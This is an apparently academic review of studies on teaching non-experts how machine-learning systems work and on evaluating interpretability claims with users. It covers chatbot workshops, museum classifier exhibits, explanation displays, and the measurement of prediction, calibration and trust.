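*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a two-hour workshop at a French school. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how language models generate text and why they make mistakes. They then practised judging answers, rewriting prompts and asking further questions, on topics unrelated to the later test. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Every problem came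 with a suggested prompt, and the pupils were not told that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the incomplete prompts, while the other pupils accepted 66.7 per cent. When workshop pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the other pupils. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete. They scored 11.38 out of 20 on the problems, compared with 10.29 for the other pupils (p = 0.040).

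The school assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. To protect the pupils' privacy, the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they could not check each judgement against the answer the pupil had received. They relied instead on separate checks showing that incomplete prompts usually produced poor answers.

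The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Like the Estonian pupils, the French pupils became more reluctant in general. They accepted fewer suggested prompts overall, and Clerc and colleagues found no significant improvement in their ability to tell complete prompts from incomplete ones. The difference was that an Estonian pupil who refused a correct answer was bound to get the puzzle wrong, because that answer was no longer among the choices, whereas a French pupil who refused a good prompt could write another. Pupils who had practised this in the workshop scored no lower on average when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept it, while untrained pupils scored about four points lower.

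Practice may therefore account for more of the French result than the explanation of how models work. Neither study can confirm this, because both lessons combined that explanation with warnings and advice. Separating their effects would require one group that learned only how a model produces text and another that received only the practical training.

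## Trying the system out instead of watching it

The French pupils practised questioning a chatbot, and most PatchLens users wrote their own prompts. As Moore's work on hidden machines showed, people who choose a system's inputs can in principle learn more than people who only watch. But they must choose inputs that distinguish between possible explanations. Computer science teachers faced this issue long before chatbots, because they wanted to know whether animations helped their students.

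### Lessons from animated algorithms

An algorithm animation shows the steps of a hand-written program as moving pictures. A sorting program might appear as a row of bars that swap places until they are in order of height. According to the review *Algorithm Visualization*, students consistently like these animations, but studies have had mixed results on whether students learn more from them. *Rethinking the evaluation of algorithm animations as learning aids* (Kehoe, Stasko and Taylor, 2001) noted that several earlier experiments had found smaller benefits than researchers had hoped.

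*A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness* (Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko, 2002) compared 24 experiments, more than 40 per cent of which had found no significant benefit. It concluded that how students used an animation seemed to matter more than what it showed them. With a sorting animation, one student might just watch the bars swap, while another enters a list of numbers and predicts which two bars will swap next. The second student has to apply the sorting rule and finds out immediately if they have misunderstood it.

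Counting significant results is a rough method, since a small experiment can easily miss a real benefit. Students with exercises to do may also spend longer on the material. But the conclusion was influential. Naps, Fleischer and colleagues, including Hundhausen, argued in *Exploring the role of visualization and engagement in computer science education* (2002) that even a well-designed visualisation has little educational value unless learners do something active with it.

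Watching can also make people overconfident. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, showed people videos of skills such as throwing darts and doing the moonwalk. Those who watched a video many times expected to do better than those who watched it once, but performed no better. In another experiment, people who had watched someone juggle bowling pins were less inclined to think that watching had improved their ability after they briefly held the pins.

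Predicting what a program will do is a different skill from juggling, so the result may not apply. Still, someone who has watched a hundred clips of a Pac-Man agent could easily believe they can predict its next move, and having them try a few times would show whether they can.

### Training a sound classifier

In *Technical Understanding from IML Hands-on Experience*, Kawabe, Nakao and colleagues (2023) invited visitors at a Japanese science museum to train a program that recognises sounds. Most came in groups, such as families. The visitors recorded sounds from online videos, sorted them into their own categories, pressed a button to train the program and then played it new sounds. A fixed network turned each second of sound into 128 numbers, and a simpler program learned from the visitors' examples how to assign those numbers to categories.

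The screen also had a map of 5,000 other sounds, and each new recording appeared on it. Sounds were close together if the network computed similar numbers, or activations, for them, and the axes had no meaning. Training the classifier did not move anything on the map, because the network stayed the same and only the simpler program learned. Visitors could therefore see how the system represented a sound, but not how it chose a category.

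Afterwards, one person from each of 63 groups answered three open questions. They were right 84 per cent of the time about what the program needs in order to learn sounds, 73 per cent about how to improve it, and 68 per cent about what determines a sound's position on the map. Kawabe and colleagues concluded that visitors had generally gained a basic understanding of machine learning.

The quiz does not establish this, because nobody took it before the session and there was no comparison group. "Recording sounds" counted as a correct answer to the first question, and visitors had just spent the session recording sounds. Staff had also given away the answer to the map question in a demonstration at the entrance, where they explained that similar sounds appear close together.

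Visitors who had never studied or built AI did slightly better on all three questions than those who had. Some of the experienced visitors thought the map's axes meant something. The experienced visitors were also more confident about how to improve the program, although 67 per cent of them got that question right, compared with 76 per cent of the others.

People who used the map most did not understand it best. The researchers sorted participants into five clusters by what they had done. One cluster recorded many sounds and spent much of its time on the map, but scored only 42 per cent on the map question. Another spent relatively little time on the whole activity, but scored 80 per cent on that question and had the best results on all three questions. The clusters were small, and people may have spent longer on the map because it confused them.

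Some visitors understood things that the quiz did not cover. One family wanted to detect the bell at a railway crossing and the trains passing through, and recorded silence as a third category. A classifier of this kind always picks one of its categories, so without silence it would have reported a bell or a train when there was neither. The family both used the system successfully and had a correct idea of how it works, though one member already had technical knowledge.

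### A toy that responds to sounds

In *TofuML*, Kawabe, Fukuda and colleagues (2025) connected the same kind of classifier to a small cube on wheels. The user puts the cube on one of six areas of a paper mat, each marked with an action such as "go forward", and records a sound for that action. After training, the cube listens and performs the action that the classifier gives the highest probability.

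In a laboratory study, 19 people tried both the cube and an on-screen version. They preferred the cube on seven of eight points, including how much it contributed to learning about AI, and found the two about equally easy to use. Another 41 people, aged 2 to 53, used the cube at a science museum for about 18 minutes on average and generally agreed that they had learned about AI.

The researchers did not test what people had learned. They did not measure the accuracy of the classifiers either, because everyone had chosen different sounds. The study therefore shows that people enjoyed the cube, but not whether they trained it well or understood it.

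Some of the recordings suggest that visitors misunderstood how the classifier works. One visitor said "go" for one action and "come back" for another, and a second shook the same maracas strongly for one action and softly for another. The classifier relies on acoustic properties, so the researchers expected it to have trouble telling such sounds apart. Yet the visitor who used spoken commands was surprised that the cube worked after only four recordings.

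The cube may have worked, but a few successes are weak evidence. A cube that guessed between two actions would be right three times in a row one time in eight. The cube's timing also made it harder to check. It listened for one second out of every two and a half and acted about three seconds after it stopped recording, so anyone who made a second sound in the meantime could easily match the movement to the wrong sound.

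### Steering a cart with the wrong theory

In *Actionable AI*, Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) measured success directly. In their computer game, a policy trained by reinforcement learning moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Players can influence the cart by moving and resizing two circles on the screen.

The 44 participants played in pairs. One player controlled the circles. The other saw the score and the gates that the cart had to pass, and told the first player where the cart should go. The researchers did not explain the cart or the circles, and told only half of the pairs that an AI was involved. Knowing this made no difference to how well the pairs played. Most participants rated themselves as fairly good with technology.

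Each pair had 30 minutes, including pauses. The researchers considered a pair to have done well if it passed more than one gate in a row on average before the pole fell or the cart left the screen. Of the 22 pairs, 14 met this standard, and the best pair averaged 11 gates.

Both circles attract the cart. At each step, the program multiplies the policy's preference for each direction by the pull of the circles in that direction, and the cart moves in the direction with the higher result. About one step in seven is random. Here are two successive moments with a large circle on the right, using invented numbers:

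| Situation | Policy's preference (left, right) | Pull of the circles (left, right) | Result (left, right) | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole nearly upright | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 2 | 0.6, 0.8 | Right |
| Pole leaning left | 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 2 | 0.9, 0.2 | Left |

The cart first moves towards the large circle, and this movement tips the pole the other way. The policy then moves the cart back under the pole, away from the circle. The second movement is easier to notice, and many players concluded that the circles pushed the cart away, like repelling magnets.

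The theory that the circles repel the cart like magnets is wrong, but it works for steering, because making the right-hand circle larger does send the cart left. It would fail if somebody switched off the balancing policy, because the circles would then pull the cart towards them.

Boulard and colleagues report that 20 of the 22 players who controlled the circles understood the system well enough to use it. Their evidence is mainly that these players felt they had an effect on the cart. The researchers argue that a usable account is more valuable to players than the true one, which might confuse them. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to win this game, but a person who had to repair the cart, or use the circles with a different policy, would need to know what the circles do.

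Passing gates is also uncertain evidence of skill. One pair passed 12 gates on their first run, before they had touched the circles, and only 12 more in the rest of the session. The best pair adjusted the circles very little, and the circles overrode the policy in fewer than 5 per cent of the cart's steps. This pair may have realised that the policy needed little help, or found a good setting by luck. The researchers measured how long the cart survived when nobody moved the circles, but not how many gates it passed, so it is unclear how much the players contributed.

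### Interactive articles against plain text

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) included the comparison groups that these studies lacked. It used four of Google's interactive articles, about language models, diversity, fairness and the assumptions behind datasets. In the last one, readers can change how a dataset defines its categories and see the effect on a classifier's results.

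The researchers analysed data from 605 adults in the United States. Each person had one topic and either used the interactive article, read a PDF with the same explanations but no simulations, or received no tutorial. Before and after, they answered multiple-choice questions about a realistic case, such as a program that screens job applications. They had to identify the problem and choose suitable remedies. The table shows average scores for two of the topics.

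| | Diversity, before and after (%) | Fairness, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive article | 69, 81 | 47, 77 |
| PDF | 60, 74 | 41, 70 |
| No tutorial | 63, 71 | 39, 75 |

The group with the interactive articles improved significantly on three of the four topics, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that interactive simulations are effective. But the other groups improved too. After adjustment for earlier scores, the PDF group scored about one percentage point lower than the interactive group, and the group with no tutorial scored about four points lower, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.642 and p = 0.127).

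People with no tutorial probably improved because the second set of questions was easier. In the first question before the tutorial, the interactive fairness group had to identify the false statement about a gunshot detector. In the first question afterwards, they had to identify the true statements about a system for rating delivery drivers. Scores on the first question rose from 32 to 77 per cent in this group, but also from 25 to 69 per cent among people who had read nothing.

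Scores on the topic of language models fell in all three conditions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that they fell because these models are less intuitive than topics like fairness. Harder questions in the second test would explain the fall equally well, and would also explain why scores fell in the group without a tutorial, although that fall was not significant.

One result does favour the interactive articles. Participants also answered questions on the three topics they had not been assigned, and those given an interactive article did better than those given no tutorial (p = 0.001), after adjustment for scores on their assigned topic. They did not do significantly better than those given the PDF, so the written explanations alone may have been enough to produce the improvement.

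How much readers scrolled and clicked mostly did not predict how much they improved. The simulations gave readers no task at which they could succeed or fail, and the test questions were about other systems, so a reader could have learned exactly how the simulated classifier responds to new categories without scoring any higher.

### Why free exploration can fail

People who explore freely often try a change once and draw a conclusion from the result. Suppose someone's sound classifier is right 70 per cent of the time, and they replace a noisy recording with a cleaner one. They think the change is equally likely to make no difference or to raise accuracy to 90 per cent. If the classifier gets the next sound right, the probability that the change helped rises only from 50 to 56 per cent, because the odds are multiplied by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. Ten correct answers in a row would raise it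 to over 92 per cent. Even then, if the person had also added more recordings, they could not tell which change had helped.

People may also try only a narrow range of inputs. In the cart game, small circles let the cart run off the screen and large ones made the pole fall. Weaker pairs often failed the same way many times in a row, whereas the best pairs had usually seen both kinds of failure before they improved. Someone who has only seen the cart leave the screen cannot know that larger circles would cause a different problem.

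Almost any result can also seem to make sense afterwards. One group at the museum found that the map placed sirens near musical instruments and trains near sounds of nature, although they thought of sirens and trains as vehicle sounds. They wrongly guessed that distance from the centre of the map mattered. They could have tested whether the map follows meaning by first predicting where a flute and a car engine would appear. The engine should be closer to the siren if position depends on meaning, while the flute probably should be if it depends on acoustic similarity.

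A teacher or a program can help by asking people for a prediction before each test, suggesting that they change one thing at a time, and having them repeat the test. It can also give them a counterexample to their explanation, as the teacher does in Angluin's theory. A score alone is not enough to correct a wrong explanation. In the cart game, players could see from the score when they had steered well, but the mistaken repelling-magnet theory also led to good steering.

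The case for guidance rests mainly on this reasoning and on the older research with animations, because none of these four studies of learned systems compared guided and free exploration of the same system. Explanatory text alone may not be enough guidance. Zhao and colleagues' interactive articles included it, but their readers did not clearly learn more than readers of a PDF.

Guidance can also give people the answers, as the museum staff did with the map, so a quiz afterwards measures only what they remember. If the guidance prescribes every step, people may never ask their own questions. The family at the railway crossing recorded silence because they needed it for the problem they had chosen.

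It may therefore be better to let people choose the question and help them test it. Another group at the museum recorded monkeys and human voices to see whether they would be close together on the map. The recordings were far apart, and the group suspected background noise in the videos. They suggested recording monkeys and people in the same room, which was hardly possible in a museum. A simple tool for adding the same background noise to both recordings would have let them begin to test their explanation on the spot.

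## How claims of interpretability are tested with users

Many of the tools described so far came with evidence that people liked them, but fewer were tested for what people learned from them. Surveys of the research suggest that this pattern is normal.

### Claims and evidence in visualisation papers

*A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) covers 71 evaluations from 67 papers published in leading visualisation and human-computer interaction venues between 2012 and 2020. It includes only papers on systems that let people interact with a machine-learning model and that the researchers had evaluated with users. For several properties, the reviewers recorded whether each paper measured the property or only gave it as a motivation.

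| Property | Definition in the survey | Evaluations that measured it | Papers that only gave it as a motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Users can observe and understand all of the model's inner workings | 2 | 13 |
| Interpretability | Users can understand why the system behaves as it does | 10 | 21 |
| Trustworthiness | Users believe that the model is correct | 7 | 12 |

By the last definition, a designer could make a bad model more trustworthy just by persuading people that it is right.

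One of the papers, on fraud detection, described trust as a main concern for banks, but its evaluation compared the tool with programs such as Excel and counted certain patterns of interaction as "insights".

The table probably makes the field look better than it is. Sperrle and colleagues most often excluded a paper because its evidence consisted of examples its authors had worked out themselves, or of case studies that ignored the human side.

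The researchers collected only comments and observations in 65 per cent of the evaluations, only numbers in 9 per cent, and both in 26 per cent. Half of the evaluations had six participants or fewer. Twenty papers had participants with high expertise in machine learning and only five had participants with low expertise, so we can learn little about non-experts from most of this research.

Case studies and expert interviews are still useful. If an expert uses a new display to find a real fault in a model, at least one person can use the display for that purpose. An expert can also tell the designers that the problem they tried to solve is one that nobody has. But in 13 per cent of the evaluations, a visualisation specialist helped the participant with the technical side, so those results do not show what participants could have done alone.

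The difficulty of recruiting experts is a fair excuse for a small study of a tool made for them. Sperrle and colleagues argue that this excuse does not apply to systems for non-experts, which researchers can and should test on a larger scale.

### How many papers test with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database. Of these, 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. After reading the 253 papers, they excluded 16 as off topic. Of the rest, 128 reported a study with people and 109 did not. The 128 papers are 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

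The true figure is almost certainly higher, because nobody checked the other 18,001 papers for studies with people. Each of the 253 papers had to contain a word such as "user" or "human" shortly before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The published list of search terms does not include "study", so the search could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study".

Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 per cent, but they also cite smaller surveys with higher figures. Nauta and colleagues found tests with users in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences. Wells and Bednarz found them in 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning. On any of these counts, most papers report no user tests of their explanations.

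The 109 papers without a study had titles or abstracts suggesting that people were involved. Some authors said their method was explainable by design and needed no test. Others compared their method's output with labels that people supplied. Such a comparison can show that a program highlights the same part of a picture as a person would, but not that anyone learns about the program from the highlighting.

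The 128 studies also varied in quality, and thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare its explanation with one that contained logical flaws or bad grammar. Participants could do either without understanding the system.

Some papers do not need a test with lay people. If scientists use an explanation to discover a principle, they can check the principle directly. Suh and colleagues accept this exception but believe it covers only a small minority of the work.

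### Designing a test

Researchers often use a classification by Doshi-Velez and Kim, which *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) summarises. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. A functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure instead of people. For a program that helps a bank decide on loans, researchers could study loan officers at work, ask online volunteers to predict the program's decisions about invented applicants, or count the items in each explanation. Counting items is cheapest but gives the least evidence that anyone understands the program.

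Suppose engineers build a display of the internal values of a delivery robot that turns left or right at junctions, and claim that the display helps local residents understand the robot. This claim is too vague to test, because "understand" could mean knowing where the robot will turn, what it is trying to do or when it fails. These can differ, as with the students in Anderson and colleagues' study, who could describe their agent better without consistently predicting it better. The engineers might therefore settle on a narrower claim, that the display helps people with no training in machine learning predict the robot's next turn.

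They should then recruit residents, or people like them, and ask what they know about machine learning. Suh and colleagues found that many researchers had tested tools meant for pilots or doctors on college students. Engineering students would be a similarly poor substitute for residents.

The engineers should randomly assign residents to watch the same footage of the robot for the same time, either with or without the display. Without this comparison, they could not tell whether people had learned from the display or from the footage. A third group could see the display with values from a different robot. If this group did as well as the group that saw the correct values, the benefit would have come from closer attention, not the information.

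The test should use junctions that participants have not seen, since residents could answer questions about familiar ones from memory. The display should be removed before the test if it is meant to teach people about the robot, but stay available if it is meant to help them while the robot is running.

### Scoring predictions

If the robot turns left at 70 per cent of junctions, a resident can score 70 per cent by always answering "left". A score of 75 per cent is therefore less impressive than it looks. One way to correct for this is to divide the improvement over the simple rule by the largest improvement possible:

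gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Here the gain is 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17, a sixth of the way from the simple rule to perfect prediction. If the engineers compared the same score with a coin toss, they would get 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50 and might think the residents had learned much more.

Even a gain of 0.17 may have little to do with the display. If residents who saw only the footage scored 74 per cent, their gain would be 0.13, and the display would have added one percentage point to the score.

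The engineers would learn more by keeping the natural mix of turns and reporting left and right turns separately than by testing equal numbers of each. With equal numbers, always answering "left" would score 50 per cent, but the result would no longer show how often residents would be right about the robot on an ordinary day. A resident who is right about 90 per cent of left turns and 40 per cent of right turns also scores 75 per cent overall in the natural mix, and evidently knows something about when the robot goes right.

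Detecting small differences like these takes many people. Suppose each resident predicts 20 turns, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The engineers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of five points at the usual threshold for significance. They would need about 36 in each group to detect a difference of ten points. With six people split into two groups, they could reliably detect only a difference of more than 30 points. Testing the same six people on more junctions would help a little, but individuals would still differ.

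### Measuring confidence

The engineers should also ask how sure residents are of each prediction, because a resident who is wrong but unsure may wait for the robot to pass. A resident who says they are 90 per cent sure of every turn but gets 14 of 20 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

People can be well calibrated without knowing which of their predictions to rely on. Suppose two other residents also get 14 right. One says 70 per cent every time. The other says 90 per cent for ten turns and gets nine of them right, then says 50 per cent for the other ten and gets five right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second can tell the easy junctions from the hard ones. A single confidence rating at the end of the test would not show this difference.

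Comparing the confidence of good and bad scorers can also mislead. In a short test, some of the lowest scorers were unlucky, so they look more overconfident than they are. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that such statistical artefacts explain part of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which non-experts overestimate their abilities, although researchers disagree about how much. One precaution is to sort people by their scores on half the questions and measure their overconfidence on the other half.

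### Predicting a system and working with it

Buçinca and colleagues warn that a test of prediction may be the wrong test if people will use the system to make decisions. In that case they call prediction a proxy task, because it stands in for the task that matters. Their two online experiments used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that classified whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time and explained its answers with either pictures of four meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

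In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the second, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals. Sixty-five of them had the AI's answers and both kinds of explanation, 19 had the answers alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions (%) | 64 | 64 |
| Predicting the AI: people who would prefer this version (%) | 62 | 38 |
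| Judging the meals: correct when the AI was right (%) | 78 | 81 |
| Judging the meals: correct when the AI was wrong (%) | 63 | 48 |
| Judging the meals: people who preferred this version (%) | 37 | 63 |

People preferred the similar meals when they had to predict the AI, but the ingredient list when they had to judge the meals. In the second experiment, they also trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, although they caught fewer of its mistakes. Designers relying on the ratings from that experiment would have chosen the explanation that left people more exposed to errors.

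Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People who had to predict the AI's answer had to study its explanations, and they found the ingredient list more demanding. People judging meals could skip the list and accept the AI's answer. The list may have made the AI seem more competent because it looked like harder work.

The comparison groups in the second experiment help to separate the effect of the AI's answers from that of its explanations. People without the AI were right 46 per cent of the time, those who saw only its answers 68 per cent, and those who also saw explanations 74 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the answers. Even with explanations, people did about as well as if they had copied the AI every time.

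The first experiment was a weak test of prediction. It had no group without explanations, and the researchers told participants how much fat each meal contained. Since the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, anyone who always predicted that it would be right would have scored 75 per cent. Against that baseline, the participants' 64 per cent is a gain of −0.44. They may have had no way of knowing how accurate the AI was, but their score is little evidence that either explanation taught them much about the AI. A better test of prediction might have produced results closer to those of the second experiment.

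Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results. Another study also supports their general point. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people a price model's coefficients helped them predict its outputs but not catch its mistakes. Still, prediction is sometimes the user's actual task rather than a proxy for it. Someone standing in the delivery robot's path needs to know where it will go, so forward simulation is the right test for that person.

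The way researchers collect comments can also affect how people behave. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 more people to judge the meals while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction experiment, whereas most people who judged meals earlier had preferred the ingredient list. Talking about the explanations probably made the 11 study them more closely. This is only a suspicion, because the sample was small and consisted mainly of graduate students. But thinking aloud is common in visualisation studies, and it could make people seem more attentive to a display than ordinary users would be.

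### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe that they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Participants learned a seven-point scale of understanding from examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question about how each worked and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings were lower after writing explanations than at the start. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures.

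One possible reason is that the word "works" has two meanings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" The person wants to know about which buttons to press, not about radio waves. Likewise, people who agree that they understand how a visualisation tool works may mean only that they can operate it.

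People may also mistake what they can observe for the mechanism behind it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests this as one reason viewers of online explainer videos overestimate what they have learned. Footage of a learned system could easily have the same effect. Someone who has watched the corridor robot walk to the exit many times knows what it does, and might give themselves a high rating for understanding how it works.

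Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion among people without technical training. They showed participants a table of 16 loan requests with a program's estimate of the risk that each borrower would default. Shading marked how much each piece of information had raised or lowered the estimate, according to a method called Shapley values. For each borrower, this method takes the difference between the estimate and the average estimate, and assigns a share of it to each piece of information.

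Suppose the average risk is 30 per cent and one applicant's risk is 50 per cent. The method might attribute 18 points to a bad credit history and 6 to a low income, and subtract 4 for a good education. These numbers apply only to that applicant. The same credit history might add only 5 points for someone else, because the program combined the answers of 100 decision trees and the effect of one piece of information could depend on the others. A viewer who has seen a few such breakdowns may think they know the program's general rule.

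Chromik and colleagues first observed 40 people using the table, then ran an online study with 107 more. Participants felt they understood less once the researchers examined their understanding. The researchers had expected people who could name the pieces of information and see their effects on some applicants to feel they understood every estimate. They also expected people to remember simple patterns that held in individual cases but not in the rest.

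Ratings can fall even if the earlier ones were not too high, because a hard test can discourage people who understood a good deal, and struggling to write an explanation can make anyone less sure of themselves. To find out which rating was more accurate, researchers need to compare both with people's scores. But a single rating taken straight after a demonstration is a poor measure of understanding if it changes as soon as people have to use what they know.

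### Reading too much into a display

A person can read a display correctly and still draw conclusions that it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested both skills with 200 people recruited online in the United Kingdom, 79 per cent of whom said they had little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. Each person saw four displays of a program that estimated someone's risk of a chronic disease from up to seven health measurements:

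- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the program overall
- a map of how one person's result would change if two of their measurements changed
- a sentence describing the smallest change that would give one person a different result
- the program itself, as an equation or a decision tree

For each display, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The display gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, people could not tell from the bar chart whether a higher insulin level would raise the estimated risk, because the bars showed how much a measurement mattered but not in which direction.

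When the display contained the answer, people were right 85 per cent of the time with the map, 68 per cent with the bar chart, 53 per cent with the sentence and 50 per cent with the program. When the answer was missing, they did worse with every display. They did best with the sentence, but even then only 39 per cent recognised that they could not know the answer.

People who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who saw that the answer was missing. The difference was significant for the bar chart and the program itself, but not for the other two displays.

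Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are more likely to mislead, but their data only partly support this. People over-interpreted the map and the bar chart significantly more often than the sentence. But in the main statistical analysis, neither the map nor the bar chart differed significantly from the program itself, which was the hardest of the four displays to understand. With only four displays, the pattern may be due more to their content than to how easy they are to read.

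The difference in confidence may also have arisen because some people who answered "cannot infer" reported low confidence when they did not know whether the statement was true, even if they were sure that it could not be inferred from the display. People also expect survey questions to have answers, and participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight on average, although it was correct four times.

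Even so, the design could improve tests of other displays. If a test of saliency maps asks only whether a Pac-Man agent is chasing a ghost or fleeing it, participants have to guess, because the map does not show which. Researchers then cannot learn whether participants realised this.

### What ratings can establish

Usability ratings are still useful, because a person who cannot operate a tool will not learn much from it. Ratings and complaints can show designers where people get stuck, as they did when PatchLens users struggled with the controls. They can also help explain a poor test score, since people may never have found the relevant part of the display.

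Preferences and trust may affect whether people use a tool outside a study. In one study that Sperrle and colleagues describe, nine of 13 participants said they would consider a familiar model over an unfamiliar one that performed better. Buçinca and colleagues likewise think that trust and preference may predict whether people attend to an explanation and follow the system's advice. They recommend using ratings alongside measures of performance.

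Higher trust is an improvement only when the system deserves it. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model after misleading explanations as after truthful ones that revealed the bias. Measured by trust alone, the misleading explanations would have looked better. *Neural Transparency* has a similar problem, because people who saw its forecast of a chatbot's personality reported more trust, but nobody tested whether the forecast helped them predict the chatbot's behaviour.

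Researchers can make trust ratings more informative by testing the same display with a good model and a bad one. Suppose people who see no display rate their trust in both models at 5 out of 7. If the display raises both ratings to 6, it has made people more trusting without helping them tell the models apart. If it raises the good model's rating to 6 and lowers the bad model's to 3, people have probably learned something about which model to rely on.
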